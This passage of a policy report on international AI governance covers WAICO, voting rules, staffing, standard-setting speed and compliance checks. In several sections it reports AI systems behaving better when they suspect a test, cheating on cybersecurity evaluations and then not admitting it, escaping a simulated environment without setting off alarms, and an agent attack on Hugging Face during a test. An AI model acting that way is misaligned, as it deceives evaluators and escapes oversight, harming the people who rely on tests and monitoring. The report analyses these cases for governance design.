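Only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese declaration that preceded it were both open to any state and strongly focused on sovereignty and development. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases made development a central goal, while six of the other seven did. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second centre of AI governance is forming, and that WAICO is the first organisation proposed as its anchor.

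The scores are rough. The emphasis formula adds three themes and subtracts only two, so an institution that stressed all five equally would score +1 and look closer to China's position than it was. Other researchers might also score the documents differently, which Guey and colleagues did not formally test. They also acknowledge that they judged WAICO by its founders' promises but several of the other institutions by legal texts that governments had already negotiated.

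Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. The Russian site Klerk gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so the date may apply only to Russia. Members have held a first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

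WAICO therefore formally exists and has members. It is less clear whether it has a working staff, because in November China's Foreign Ministry was still promising to get it physically running.

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mostly developing countries, overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, and have no political test for members. The first membership list mostly fits the first two predictions. The original signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian states, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to the news site Arab48. None belonged to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, but Brazil and Serbia are also in the Global Partnership. The third prediction also looks right so far. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according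 to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

### What rival bodies would change

A serious objection to starting with a club of like-minded states is that the countries left out may found a rival institution instead of waiting to be invited. Political scientists call founding a new institution to challenge an existing one "competitive regime creation", and Guey and colleagues think WAICO may be an example.

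A rival can also weaken the penalties meant to make a club grow. In the example, a penalty of $0.16 billion was enough to bring in the last two countries. If a rival bloc could supply half of what the club withheld, staying out would cost them only $0.08 billion, and they would stay out. China can already offer its own chips and open-weight models to countries that the United States refuses to supply.

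However, WAICO is only weak evidence that exclusion causes rivalry. China has long wanted to help write the rules for AI and might have founded its own organisation even if Western governments had invited it into all of theirs. WAICO also concentrates on practical cooperation and on building skills in poorer countries, which need not conflict with safety tests elsewhere. Guey and colleagues think it is best suited to being a place where developing countries agree on a common position before they go to larger forums.

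Countries can sometimes join both groups. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the Call for Control two months after his country helped to found WAICO. According to Xinhua, he had told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Countries that belong to both groups could pass information between them, as long as neither group punishes countries for belonging to the other.

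### A universal body, a frontier agreement or a growing club

A universal body suits work that asks little of its members and becomes more useful as more countries join, such as sharing warnings about software flaws. Every country has computers to protect, and none gains much from keeping the others ignorant. The United States and China may tolerate such a body more easily than one that regulates. According to Global Issues, the United States planned to send a senior diplomat to the Bridgetown summit, where countries were not due to negotiate an agreement, and organisers expected Chinese experts too.

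Developing countries would want more than warnings in return for their support. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. This would cost money, but it would give governments a reason to stay in an organisation whose safety rules mostly concern foreign companies.

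A universal body would be a slow way to set strict rules on how companies test and release frontier models, and most of its members would have nothing to regulate. An agreement between the United States and China could cover 90% of the computing power. But it would depend entirely on their relationship, and they might agree on limits that suited their companies and left everyone else at risk. Other countries could reduce this danger by insisting on seeing the test results and incident reports, even if they could not change the limits.

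A club that expands is the most realistic starting point if those two governments will not agree on limits. The Call's signatories could develop shared tests and a common format for incident reports now, and offer both to American and Chinese companies. They should expect modest results until the frontier states join. They should also choose entry conditions carefully, because a club that admits only democracies rules out China, whose best models were almost level with America's in March 2026. A requirement to report serious incidents and allow independent tests would be harder to meet than a declaration of shared values, but any government could meet it without changing its political system.

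## Decision-making: votes, staff and companies

Even if American and Chinese companies reported incidents to an international organisation, its members would still have to decide how to respond. Ho and colleagues say the organisation's effectiveness would depend partly on its governance. They do not define the word, but it most naturally means the organisation's internal rules on who makes decisions, who prepares them, who pays, and who can challenge the result.

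### How four organisations decide

The IAEA, ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, all make decisions differently.

| Organisation | Who decides | How countries get a seat | What it takes to pass a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A Board of 35 | 13 for advanced nuclear technology, 22 by election with a quota for each region | A majority, or two-thirds for the budget |
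| ICAO | A Council of 40 | Election by all members, in three groups | A majority, or two-thirds for technical standards |
| FATF | All members, in a Plenary | Admission by the existing members | Consensus |
| GEF | A Council of 32 | 16 seats for developing countries, 14 for developed ones, 2 for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | Consensus if possible, otherwise 60% of participating countries and 60% of contributions |

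The IAEA's Statute reserves seats on its 35-member Board for technological leaders. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten member states "most advanced" in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any region the ten leave out. All member states elect the rest. The leading nuclear countries can therefore count on a seat, but each has only one vote in 35.

Governments have argued about these seats since before the IAEA existed (Mayhew, 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*). In the 1956 negotiations, India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". Egypt thought countries claiming to be the most advanced should have to prove it.

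An AI organisation would have trouble with that proof. The best American and Chinese models performed almost equally well in March 2026 despite the gap in computing power, so how far apart the two countries ranked would depend on whether the organisation measured performance or computing power. In 1988 an IAEA working group tested six formulas for sharing out seats and concluded that no single factor would produce an ideal Board.

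Seats are also hard to change later. In 1999 the IAEA's members agreed to enlarge the Board to 43, but the change takes effect only after two-thirds of them formally accept it. Mayhew reports that 68 had done so by 2025, out of the 120 needed. That threshold had risen from 96 in 2007 because the IAEA kept admitting members. Twelve members still belong to no regional group, so they cannot stand for election.

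All ICAO members elect the Council by secret ballot from three groups, which are the most important countries in air transport, those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and those that make the Council geographically balanced. Even a major country can lose, as Russia did in 2022 and 2025 when it failed to win a seat in the first group. Both times the members gave the empty seat to the third group, according to ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026).

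ICAO enlarged its Council from 36 to 40 in June 2026, almost ten years after members had signed the amendment. Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the new seats in November, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reports. A seat is expensive for a small country, because each Council member pays for a permanent delegation in Montréal. Some neighbouring countries share the cost by taking turns holding a seat. A country without a seat can join a discussion that especially affects it but cannot vote.

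Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the Plenary of all FATF members takes every decision by consensus, and there is no small governing council. Consensus usually means that nobody objects strongly enough to block a decision. Reaching consensus is manageable partly because FATF lists only 38 member countries and territories. FATF suspended one of them, Russia, in February 2023. Russia is unlikely to have agreed, so consensus may not give every member a veto in practice.

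The GEF had to satisfy rich donors, who mainly wanted to protect the global environment, and poorer recipients, who often cared more about local problems such as erosion and a lack of clean water. Under its rules of procedure (GEF, 2024), the seats on its Council balance fair representation against donors' funding, and each seat represents a group of countries. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a double majority, so neither side can impose it on the other.

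### An AI organisation with 100 members

Suppose 100 countries join an AI organisation. Country A has 75% of their computing power, Country B has 15%, and the other 98 share the remaining 10% equally. A and B have the American and Chinese shares of the world's largest AI supercomputers. The voting rule determines who can pass or block a safety rule:

| Voting rule | Smallest group that can pass a safety rule | Who can block it |
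|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | Any 51 members | Any 50 members |
| One vote each, two-thirds majority | Any 67 members | Any 34 members |
| Votes weighted by computing power, simple majority | A alone | A alone |
| Consensus | All 100 members | Any one member |
| Double majority: 60% of members and 60% of computing power | A and any 59 others | A alone, or any 41 members |
| Double majority: 60% of members and 90% of computing power | A, B and any 58 others | A alone, B alone, or any 41 members |

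If each country had one vote, the 98 smaller countries could pass strict rules for frontier developers even if A and B voted against them. But A and B could ignore the rules or leave the organisation. Under the earlier assumptions about computing power, rules that apply everywhere except in A and B would remove only 8% of the danger.

Weighting votes by computing power has the opposite problem. A could write the rules by itself, and the other 99 members would have little reason to attend. It would also be odd for a safety organisation to give countries more votes for building data centres.

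Consensus protects every member, but it gets harder to reach as an organisation grows. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, all 38 members of one organisation would agree 68% of the time, while all 100 members of a larger one would agree only 37% of the time. In practice, negotiators would probably keep weakening the text until the objections stopped, so requiring consensus would lead to slower and vaguer rules as well as failed proposals.

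A double majority is a better compromise, but the GEF's thresholds would not work here. If a rule needed support from 60% of members, together holding 60% of computing power, A and 59 allies could pass one that B opposed. If A is the United States and B is China, China would be unlikely to join on those terms. Raising the computing power threshold to 90% would give B a veto as well as A. If A and B each had 45% of computing power, a 60% threshold would be enough to protect both.

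The 90% version still gives small countries some power, because any 41 of them can stop A and B from imposing a rule that suits only A's and B's companies. But they cannot make A or B accept anything. Many people would call that unfair, since the citizens of all 100 countries are exposed to the danger. The veto is easier to defend for binding limits on developers, which need A's and B's cooperation anyway, than for publishing a report or warning members about an incident, which a simple majority could decide.

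The voting weights should also be easy to update. If computing power spread quickly or stopped being a good measure of capability, an organisation that needed two-thirds of its members to ratify every change could be stuck with the wrong weights for decades. The founding treaty could instead let members revise the weights by vote every two or three years, but A and B would probably insist on a veto over the revisions.

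### Staff who can act independently

Voting rules matter less if the staff who prepare the decisions answer to one government. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall studied why some international organisations perform better than others. He scored about 50 organisations using official evaluations by governments that fund them, and surveyed staff about how freely they could set policy. He also compared organisations that work on food security.

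Organisations whose staff had more freedom tended to perform better. Lall concluded that the main obstacle to good performance was governments pursuing narrow national interests, rather than officials escaping control. A founding treaty could not guarantee the staff's freedom, which depended more on alliances with groups other than governments and on work so technical that governments found it hard to interfere.

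The study compares organisations at one point in time, so governments may be leaving organisations alone because they are successful, rather than the reverse. Aid donors also judge organisations by their own priorities, and delivering food is different from testing dangerous AI models. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely on a charter clause about independence.

The IAEA's Statute bars staff from taking instructions from any government, and members promise not to influence them. But the Board appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, for only four years at a time, and the Director General works under the Board's control.

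Expertise is one of at least three other things an AI organisation's staff would need to be independent. AI companies pay far more than international organisations, so the organisation would probably have to offer unusually high salaries or borrow people from companies, universities and national AI safety institutes. Borrowed staff bring current knowledge, but they may hesitate to criticise an employer they expect to return to. Lall's point about technical work may also be less reassuring here, because work that governments cannot follow may protect staff from governments but leave them dependent on companies that can follow it.

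Another is secure funding. IAEA members share its costs on a scale modelled on the UN's, and a member loses its vote only when it owes two years of contributions. Under the same rule, a frontier state that paid a quarter of an AI organisation's budget could stop paying and keep its vote for about two years, while the organisation would immediately lose a quarter of its income. Payments committed several years ahead and a reserve fund would weaken the threat of withheld payments. Relying on company donations instead would make the organisation dependent on those companies.

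Finally, staff need access to the models. METR and Redwood Research could correct OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI had invited them to investigate. An organisation that needed permission for each investigation could hardly investigate a company that refused, so its members would need to have their own laws requiring access in place before an incident happened.

### What role companies should have

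Companies know more about frontier models than anyone else, which makes it hard to write sensible rules without them. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) proposes three layers of AI governance, with industry standards as the basis for both domestic regulation and international governance. Microsoft argues that industry's contribution is important because private companies are pioneering the technology.

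This makes sensible use of practical knowledge, but it would also give companies influence over everything built on the first layer. If an industry standard left out an important kind of test, national regulators and the international organisation might both copy the omission without noticing. Microsoft sells AI products, so it benefits from rules that resemble what it already does. Governments could reduce this risk by having staff, independent researchers and rival companies write competing drafts.

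Companies could take part as advisers, observers or voting members. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) treats them as advisers, consulting the private sector while it develops standards, but only its members adopt the standards. Advisers can point out that a proposed test is impossible or easy to cheat, and governments can still ignore their advice.

Observers attend meetings and see how a proposal develops, so they have more chances to influence it. FATF's observers, mostly international bodies, have to endorse its standards before they can take part. An AI organisation could set a similar condition by admitting only companies that report serious incidents and accept independent tests. It should also admit researchers and civil-society groups, because companies can afford to send people to every meeting and might otherwise be the only outsiders present.

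Votes for companies are harder to justify. The International Labour Organization gives employers' delegates a vote, but workers' delegates vote too. AI has no obvious equivalent of the workers, since almost anyone could be harmed. Also, most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so giving them votes would mainly strengthen the two countries that already have the most influence.

Even without a vote, companies can capture an organisation by persuading governments to vote in their interest. The decision rule determines how many governments they need. In the 100-member example, a company that wants to block a safety rule must persuade 50 governments under a simple majority, but only one under consensus, and it can choose whichever is easiest to persuade. Under the stricter double majority, persuading either A or B is enough. The veto that persuades the frontier states to join therefore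 also protects their companies, at least while those companies can influence their government.

Conflict-of-interest rules can help a little. ICAO's founding convention bars a country's representative on the Council from having a financial interest in an international airline. An AI organisation could similarly bar its delegates and senior staff from owning shares in AI companies, and make staff wait a year or two before joining a company they have tested. It could also publish records of its meetings with companies and their comments on draft rules, so that outsiders could see who had asked for a change.

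### Trade secrets and state secrets

A developer that lets outsiders test its model risks exposing training methods that cost it billions of dollars. Its government may also worry that an official from a rival country will learn how to attack its networks. Ho and colleagues think that information security could ease some of this fear, and that automated monitoring might allow closer inspection without revealing secrets.

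The IAEA forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. It also consults a country before choosing inspectors to send there. An AI organisation could adopt both rules, run its tests on the developer's computers and let staff take away only the results. A country could still cause difficulties by rejecting every inspector from a rival state, but it might accept a mixed team from countries that both rivals trusted.

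A ban on disclosing any confidential information could be dangerous, however. Suppose staff discovered that a model could break into hospital systems, and the developer called the discovery a trade secret. The rules should decide in advance what staff may disclose. They could keep how a model works confidential while allowing staff to warn affected governments about what it can do.

Even this line can be hard to draw, as with the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, because attackers who learn which algorithms are affected know where to look. Staff could have told each government which of its systems to upgrade first without giving a reason, but attackers might still have worked out which algorithms were affected from a long enough list.

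### Acting within days

An organisation that deals with urgent risks should not need a vote to issue a warning. FATF's Plenary normally meets in February, June and October, whereas the attack on Hugging Face peaked within three days. ICAO's Council is in session for most of the year, but 40 delegates would still have to ask their capitals for instructions. The head of the staff should be able to warn members immediately and call an emergency meeting.

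Members could keep control by voting to withdraw a warning after it is issued. The World Trade Organization uses an extreme version of this for trade disputes, where a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. In the 100-member example, a warning could stand unless 60% of members with 60% of the computing power voted to cancel it. Country A could not suppress a warning about one of its companies without persuading 59 other members.

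A company or country should be able to appeal, because a false alarm could ruin a product or start a diplomatic crisis. Whether a decision stays in force during the appeal is as important as who hears it. Under the convention reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an appeal suspends most Council decisions until a court or tribunal has ruled, but a decision about whether an international airline is following the convention normally stays in force. An AI organisation could likewise keep safety warnings in force during an appeal while suspending lasting restrictions. Warnings should also expire after a few weeks unless the staff produce new evidence, so that a mistaken warning does not last for the whole appeal.

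These powers would be of little use unless staff already had the money, expertise and access to investigate. If staff had to negotiate for access after an attack began, their warning would come too late. The exact number of Council seats matters much less in an emergency, although it could determine whether countries trust the warning.

Ordering a company to stop a test is a much greater power than warning people about the test, and the frontier states are unlikely to give that power to an international official. The US or Chinese government would have to give the order, so the staff would need to know whom to call in each government at any hour.

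## Standard-setting for a technology that changes within months

An AI organisation could warn its members about a dangerous model within a day, but it could take years to write standards for all such models. This worried Ho and colleagues, because AI can change a great deal in that time.

### One test in four forms

People use "standard" loosely, so it helps to compare a standard with a principle, a binding rule and a certificate. Suppose governments want developers to test models for dangerous hacking skills before releasing them.

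| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Developers should know what a model can do before they release it. | How to find out, and which skills are dangerous |
| Standard | Testers give the model 100 hacking tasks on an isolated network, with its safeguards off, and count how many it completes. | Whether anyone has to run the test |
| Binding rule | A company may not release a model in this country if it has not run the test, or if the model completed more than 20 tasks. | Whether a particular company obeyed |
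| Certificate | A qualified tester confirms that this model took the test in March and completed 12 tasks. | Whether the test was a good one |

Companies can ignore International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards unless a law or a customer requires them. The standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are closer to binding rules, because a country that does not follow one must notify ICAO of the difference.

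Buyers might overestimate what a certificate proves, because a dangerous model could still earn one if the 100 tasks were too easy or the testers gave the model too little time.

### What an AI body could standardise

Evaluations are the most obvious candidate for standardisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices work through a simulation of steps towards a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without, and testers measure how much the model helps. A standard would have to specify what background the novices have, how much time they get and whether the model's safeguards are on. Otherwise, two laboratories could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

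Risk thresholds are the results at which extra duties begin. Some developers already set their own, such as a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. In a letter to Britain's prime minister published on 30 November 2026, the leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) objected that developers decide how much danger is acceptable and that outsiders often cannot check. They promised draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering monitoring, automated research and risk management.

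Standards for the security of model weights could last longer. RAND's 2024 report on the subject defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. The best defences will change, but the descriptions of attackers can stay much the same. A form for incident reports could also last for years, since governments will still want to know what happened, which model was involved, who was affected and whether the danger is over.

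Anthropic has suggested other measurements that every frontier developer could publish, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. They cover how much of a company's AI research its own models carry out, how closely it monitors its agents and how much computing power it uses for AI research. These measurements could show that a company's research is advancing faster than its ability to check that research, though not whether a particular model is safe.

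### Which models the rules should cover

Billions of people use AI, mostly for things that need no international attention. Ho and colleagues want the organisation to concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, but admit it will be hard to decide which systems those are.

The simplest trigger is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, without running any tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26.

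Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed the weakness of regulating models by training computation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a rule that covered only models above that threshold would have missed them, even though some advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their computation had typically been too high, so an outside regulator might have wrongly thought the rule covered them.

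Lowering the threshold helps only for a while because, as Epoch AI notes, better software keeps reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Suppose the computation needed for a dangerous skill falls by two-thirds every year, and training a model with that skill takes 10^26 operations today. In just over two years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^25. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rules would then cover more and more developers whose models are not dangerous.

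OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity instead, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Unlike computation, perplexity improves when a developer finds better training methods. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but notes that companies' scores are hard to compare because they depend on the data and on how a developer splits text into units. Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training. OpenAI's models hardly changed by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages, so a threshold based on perplexity would have missed most of it.

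Capability is closer to what governments care about, but it is hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the research group METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. If strict rules had applied to models that could complete 24-hour tasks, nobody could have said with confidence whether they covered this one. The range was wide partly because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few to show the limit of its abilities.

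AISI's longest hacking task, which took a human expert 12 hours, was too short, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI also limited how much text each model could process. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a result. A standard would need a similar limit to make scores comparable, but a real attacker could let a model process more text.

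A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that AI capability has no common unit like degrees Celsius, so a ten-point rise on one test may mean much more than a ten-point rise on another. This is a good argument against a single overall capability score, but it is less of a problem for a threshold that names a particular task, such as taking control of a test network without human help.

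A trigger based on use applies when someone uses a system in a sensitive setting. The EU's high-risk duties work this way and cover uses such as hiring. This approach works well for dealing with a biased recruitment program, but it is a poor way to prevent damage from a frontier model. It would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test.

The three triggers work better together than alone. Developers could report every training run above 10^25 operations, which takes little effort, and then test those models for specified dangerous skills. The organisation could also require tests of a smaller model that performed as well as the leading ones, much as the EU can designate models below its threshold. Containment rules would apply whenever a company gave many capable agents access to real networks, even if only for internal use.

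### Tests that models recognise

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, rather than what it can do. AISI ran such tests on a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a standard allows misbehaviour in at most 1% of test cases, and a model misbehaves in 0.5% of the cases where it suspects a test and 10% of those where it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it misbehaves in about 0.9% of cases overall and passes. In ordinary use, where it might suspect nothing, it could misbehave ten times as often as the standard allows. Only about 40 of every 1,000 test cases, those where the model does not suspect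 a test, could reveal this higher rate.

Those numbers are invented. A model can notice a test without acting differently because of it, and in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for confusing the two. In 43% of the transcripts from one Anthropic audit, internal signs linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a choice it made. Anthropic did not show whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

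OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing them.

This is a reason to be wary of pass marks. If a new model does much worse than the last one on the same test, its developer should find out why before releasing it. But a score below 1% does not show that a model will misbehave less than 1% of the time in real use. A standard could require developers to repeat each test with fewer clues that it is a test, and to compare the results with records of real use. Bad results should lead to stricter safeguards, but developers should contain their agents whatever the results.

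Capability tests can underrate a model that holds back and overrate one that cheats. AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Because the errors can go either way, a regulator cannot correct for them by adding a fixed safety margin.

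Even when a test is accurate, a standard that does not specify which figure to report lets each company choose the more flattering one. AISI measured how often models could escape a weakly protected simulated environment without setting off an alarm. Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

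Better monitoring of real use could make up for some of the weaknesses of tests, but monitoring is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one of the recent incidents in which AI systems did not behave as intended happened during AISI's own testing.

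Publishing more information may not solve this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and argues that disclosure works when a company is hiding something simple, such as the formula behind a sentencing tool. It works less well when the system behaves differently under evaluation, since even full access to its weights may not reveal what it would do elsewhere. Rost rated all six cases himself and offers the argument as a hypothesis.

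### How long standards take

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, tasks would become many times longer while an international body worked on a standard:

| Procedure | Usual time | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standard, from proposal to publication | About 3 years | About 200 times |
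| ICAO standard, from proposal until it applies | About 2 years and 8 months | About 110 times |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) amendment, from adoption until it takes effect | 18 to 24 months | 14 to 34 times |

The last column extends a short trend much further than anyone has measured, so it shows only how much slower standard-setting is than AI progress. The trend could slow down, but the next two models that AISI tested were ahead of it. METR has also estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

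Drafting takes up most of the time ICAO needs to set a standard. ICAO says that a proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption. After the Council adopts a standard, members have three months to register disapproval, and the standard becomes effective about four months after adoption unless a majority disapprove. It starts to apply roughly four months later, and ICAO requires any country whose practice will differ from the standard to report this at least a month before then. Changing the date on which a standard starts to apply takes another amendment, as the United States and Thailand complained in a paper to ICAO.

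IMO, which regulates shipping, had a worse problem with governments that did nothing. Early shipping conventions usually required two-thirds of their members to accept an amendment before it took effect. IMO adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Governments had to write a new convention in 1974 to put the changes into effect.

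The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical annexes. An amendment to those annexes takes effect automatically unless more than a third of member governments object, or governments that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Governments normally have two years to object, which IMO can shorten to one, and the amendment takes effect six months after that period ends. It binds every member except those that objected, according to the treaty text reproduced by i-law. Changes to the convention's main articles still bind only the governments that expressly accept them.

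Tacit acceptance made technical updates much faster because governments that did nothing no longer held them up. It does not help when governments refuse to adopt a rule in the first place. In October 2025 IMO was due to adopt a fuel standard and a price on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that it adjourned without a decision after a US-led group pushed for delay and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against supporters. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that IMO's members put off the decision again on 4 December 2026. An AI standard that the United States strongly opposed could be blocked in the same way, even if the formal procedure were quick.

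### Europe's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act sets out broad duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and keeping records, and leaves European standards bodies to work out the technical details of how companies should meet them. A company that follows the resulting standards is presumed to comply with the law.

The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. Most of the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because companies still had no standards to follow. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

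The late standards were probably not the only cause of the delay, since companies had also lobbied for more time. But the lack of standards gave the Commission a good reason to delay, because smaller companies in particular would have struggled to interpret the duties without them. Anyone who can slow down the drafting of standards can also postpone a law that cannot start without them.

The EU worked faster on general-purpose models. A small group of independent experts with a fixed deadline began drafting a code of practice in autumn 2024 and, after consulting about a thousand participants, finished it in July 2025. They were roughly two months late, but the code was ready before the duties it explained took effect that August. It is voluntary and less detailed than a technical standard, but it took less than a year to write, while the standards committees had not finished their work after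 three.

### A design that could keep up

Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI organisation could work with faster-moving expert bodies and use expedited procedures. One way to do this would be to separate what should last from what will soon be out of date. The time limits below are suggestions:

- A treaty would contain the lasting duties: to test powerful models, protect their weights and report serious incidents. Changing these would require each government's express agreement.
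- Technical annexes would contain the test methods, thresholds and report forms. Experts from national AI safety institutes and universities would revise the tests every six months, and a revision would take effect after 60 days unless enough members objected.
- If an incident revealed a danger that the annexes had missed, the experts could issue an interim standard within a week. It would lapse after 90 days unless it went through the ordinary procedure.
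- Each test would expire after a year unless the experts renewed it.
- A single country could refuse a particular test if it published its reasons and used a comparable one.

The ordinary procedure would take about eight months. At AISI's estimated rate, the hacking tasks AI can complete would become about three times longer in that time, instead of 110 times longer.

If the duty to test expired along with each test, a country that disliked the rules could escape them by blocking every replacement and waiting. The duty should therefore stay in the treaty, and when a test expires, developers should use the latest test from a recognised national institute until members agree on a new one.

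In the Hugging Face incident, an interim standard on isolating test networks could have been ready by 4 July 2026, a week before the attack peaked, if OpenAI had reported its security alarm of 27 June the same day. The standard would have been more useful to other companies running similar tests than to OpenAI, which did not need it to stop its own test. It would still have depended on someone reporting the alarm.

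Members would also need to choose carefully how many objections can block an annex. If they copied IMO's rule but used computing power in place of shipping tonnage, the United States could block any annex alone. As with voting, it may refuse to take part without that power.

### Consent and bad science

One objection to this design is that governments would not really have consented to the rules. A parliament might ratify a treaty that requires a modest test and find two years later that its annex requires a far more expensive one. A government's silence is also weak evidence of agreement. ICAO alone manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a small ministry in Barbados may not object to a new one because nobody there has had time to read it.

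Governments can reduce this problem by limiting what an annex may change. Replacing old hacking tasks with harder ones is a technical change, but lowering a threshold so that the rules cover fifty more companies is a political decision and should need a vote. A mistake would do Barbados fairly little harm, because rules on testing frontier models would apply to hardly anyone there. The staff could still send every member a short explanation of each change and its likely cost.

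If the organisation published its test tasks, developers could train their models to pass them. But keeping the tasks secret makes consent harder, because governments cannot sensibly object to tasks they have not seen. The annex could publish the type and difficulty of the tasks, while a few experts chosen by different countries checked the tasks themselves in private.

The other objection is that early rules might entrench bad science. The 10^26 threshold seemed reasonable when California adopted it in 2025, but within a year several leading models fell below it. Companies that have built their procedures around a test may also resist changing it. Expiry dates help because an old test would lapse unless the experts justified keeping it.

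Frequent changes also cause problems. If every version of a test is different, nobody can tell whether models have become more dangerous or the tasks have become easier. The experts could keep some old tasks in each new version so that results remain comparable. Companies would also need to know when changes were coming, which is a good reason to fix two revision dates a year.

A standard could require companies to isolate their test networks now, but it does not need a pass mark for everything yet. For alignment tests, an annex could at first require developers to run them and publish their methods and results. The experts could add a pass mark once they knew how much a model's behaviour changes when its inputs look like a test.

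## Compliance: checking members and giving them reasons to comply

A standard that requires developers to isolate their test networks does little good if one of them ignores it and nobody notices. An organisation therefore needs ways to check what its members do and to give them reasons to comply.

### Four ways to check

The least intrusive way to check compliance is for governments to report on themselves. In a peer review, officials from other countries read the report, visit and ask questions. In an audit of the national regulator, the organisation's own staff check whether the regulator has the money, expertise and legal powers to do its job, and whether it uses them. The most intrusive method is to send inspectors into companies and data centres.

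Nobody was monitoring OpenAI in any of these ways when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but we can guess what each method would have revealed.

| Method | What it could have detected | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting by the US government | That few American rules covered models used only inside companies | The attack, which OpenAI itself took about a week to trace to its own agents |
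| Peer review | The same gap in the rules, even if the American report had left it out | Whether OpenAI had isolated its test network |
| Audit of the American regulator | That no official was checking such tests | A fault at a company the regulator had not examined |
| Inspection of OpenAI | Agents reaching the internet in late May, and the security alarm of 27 June | Tests that OpenAI had not declared |

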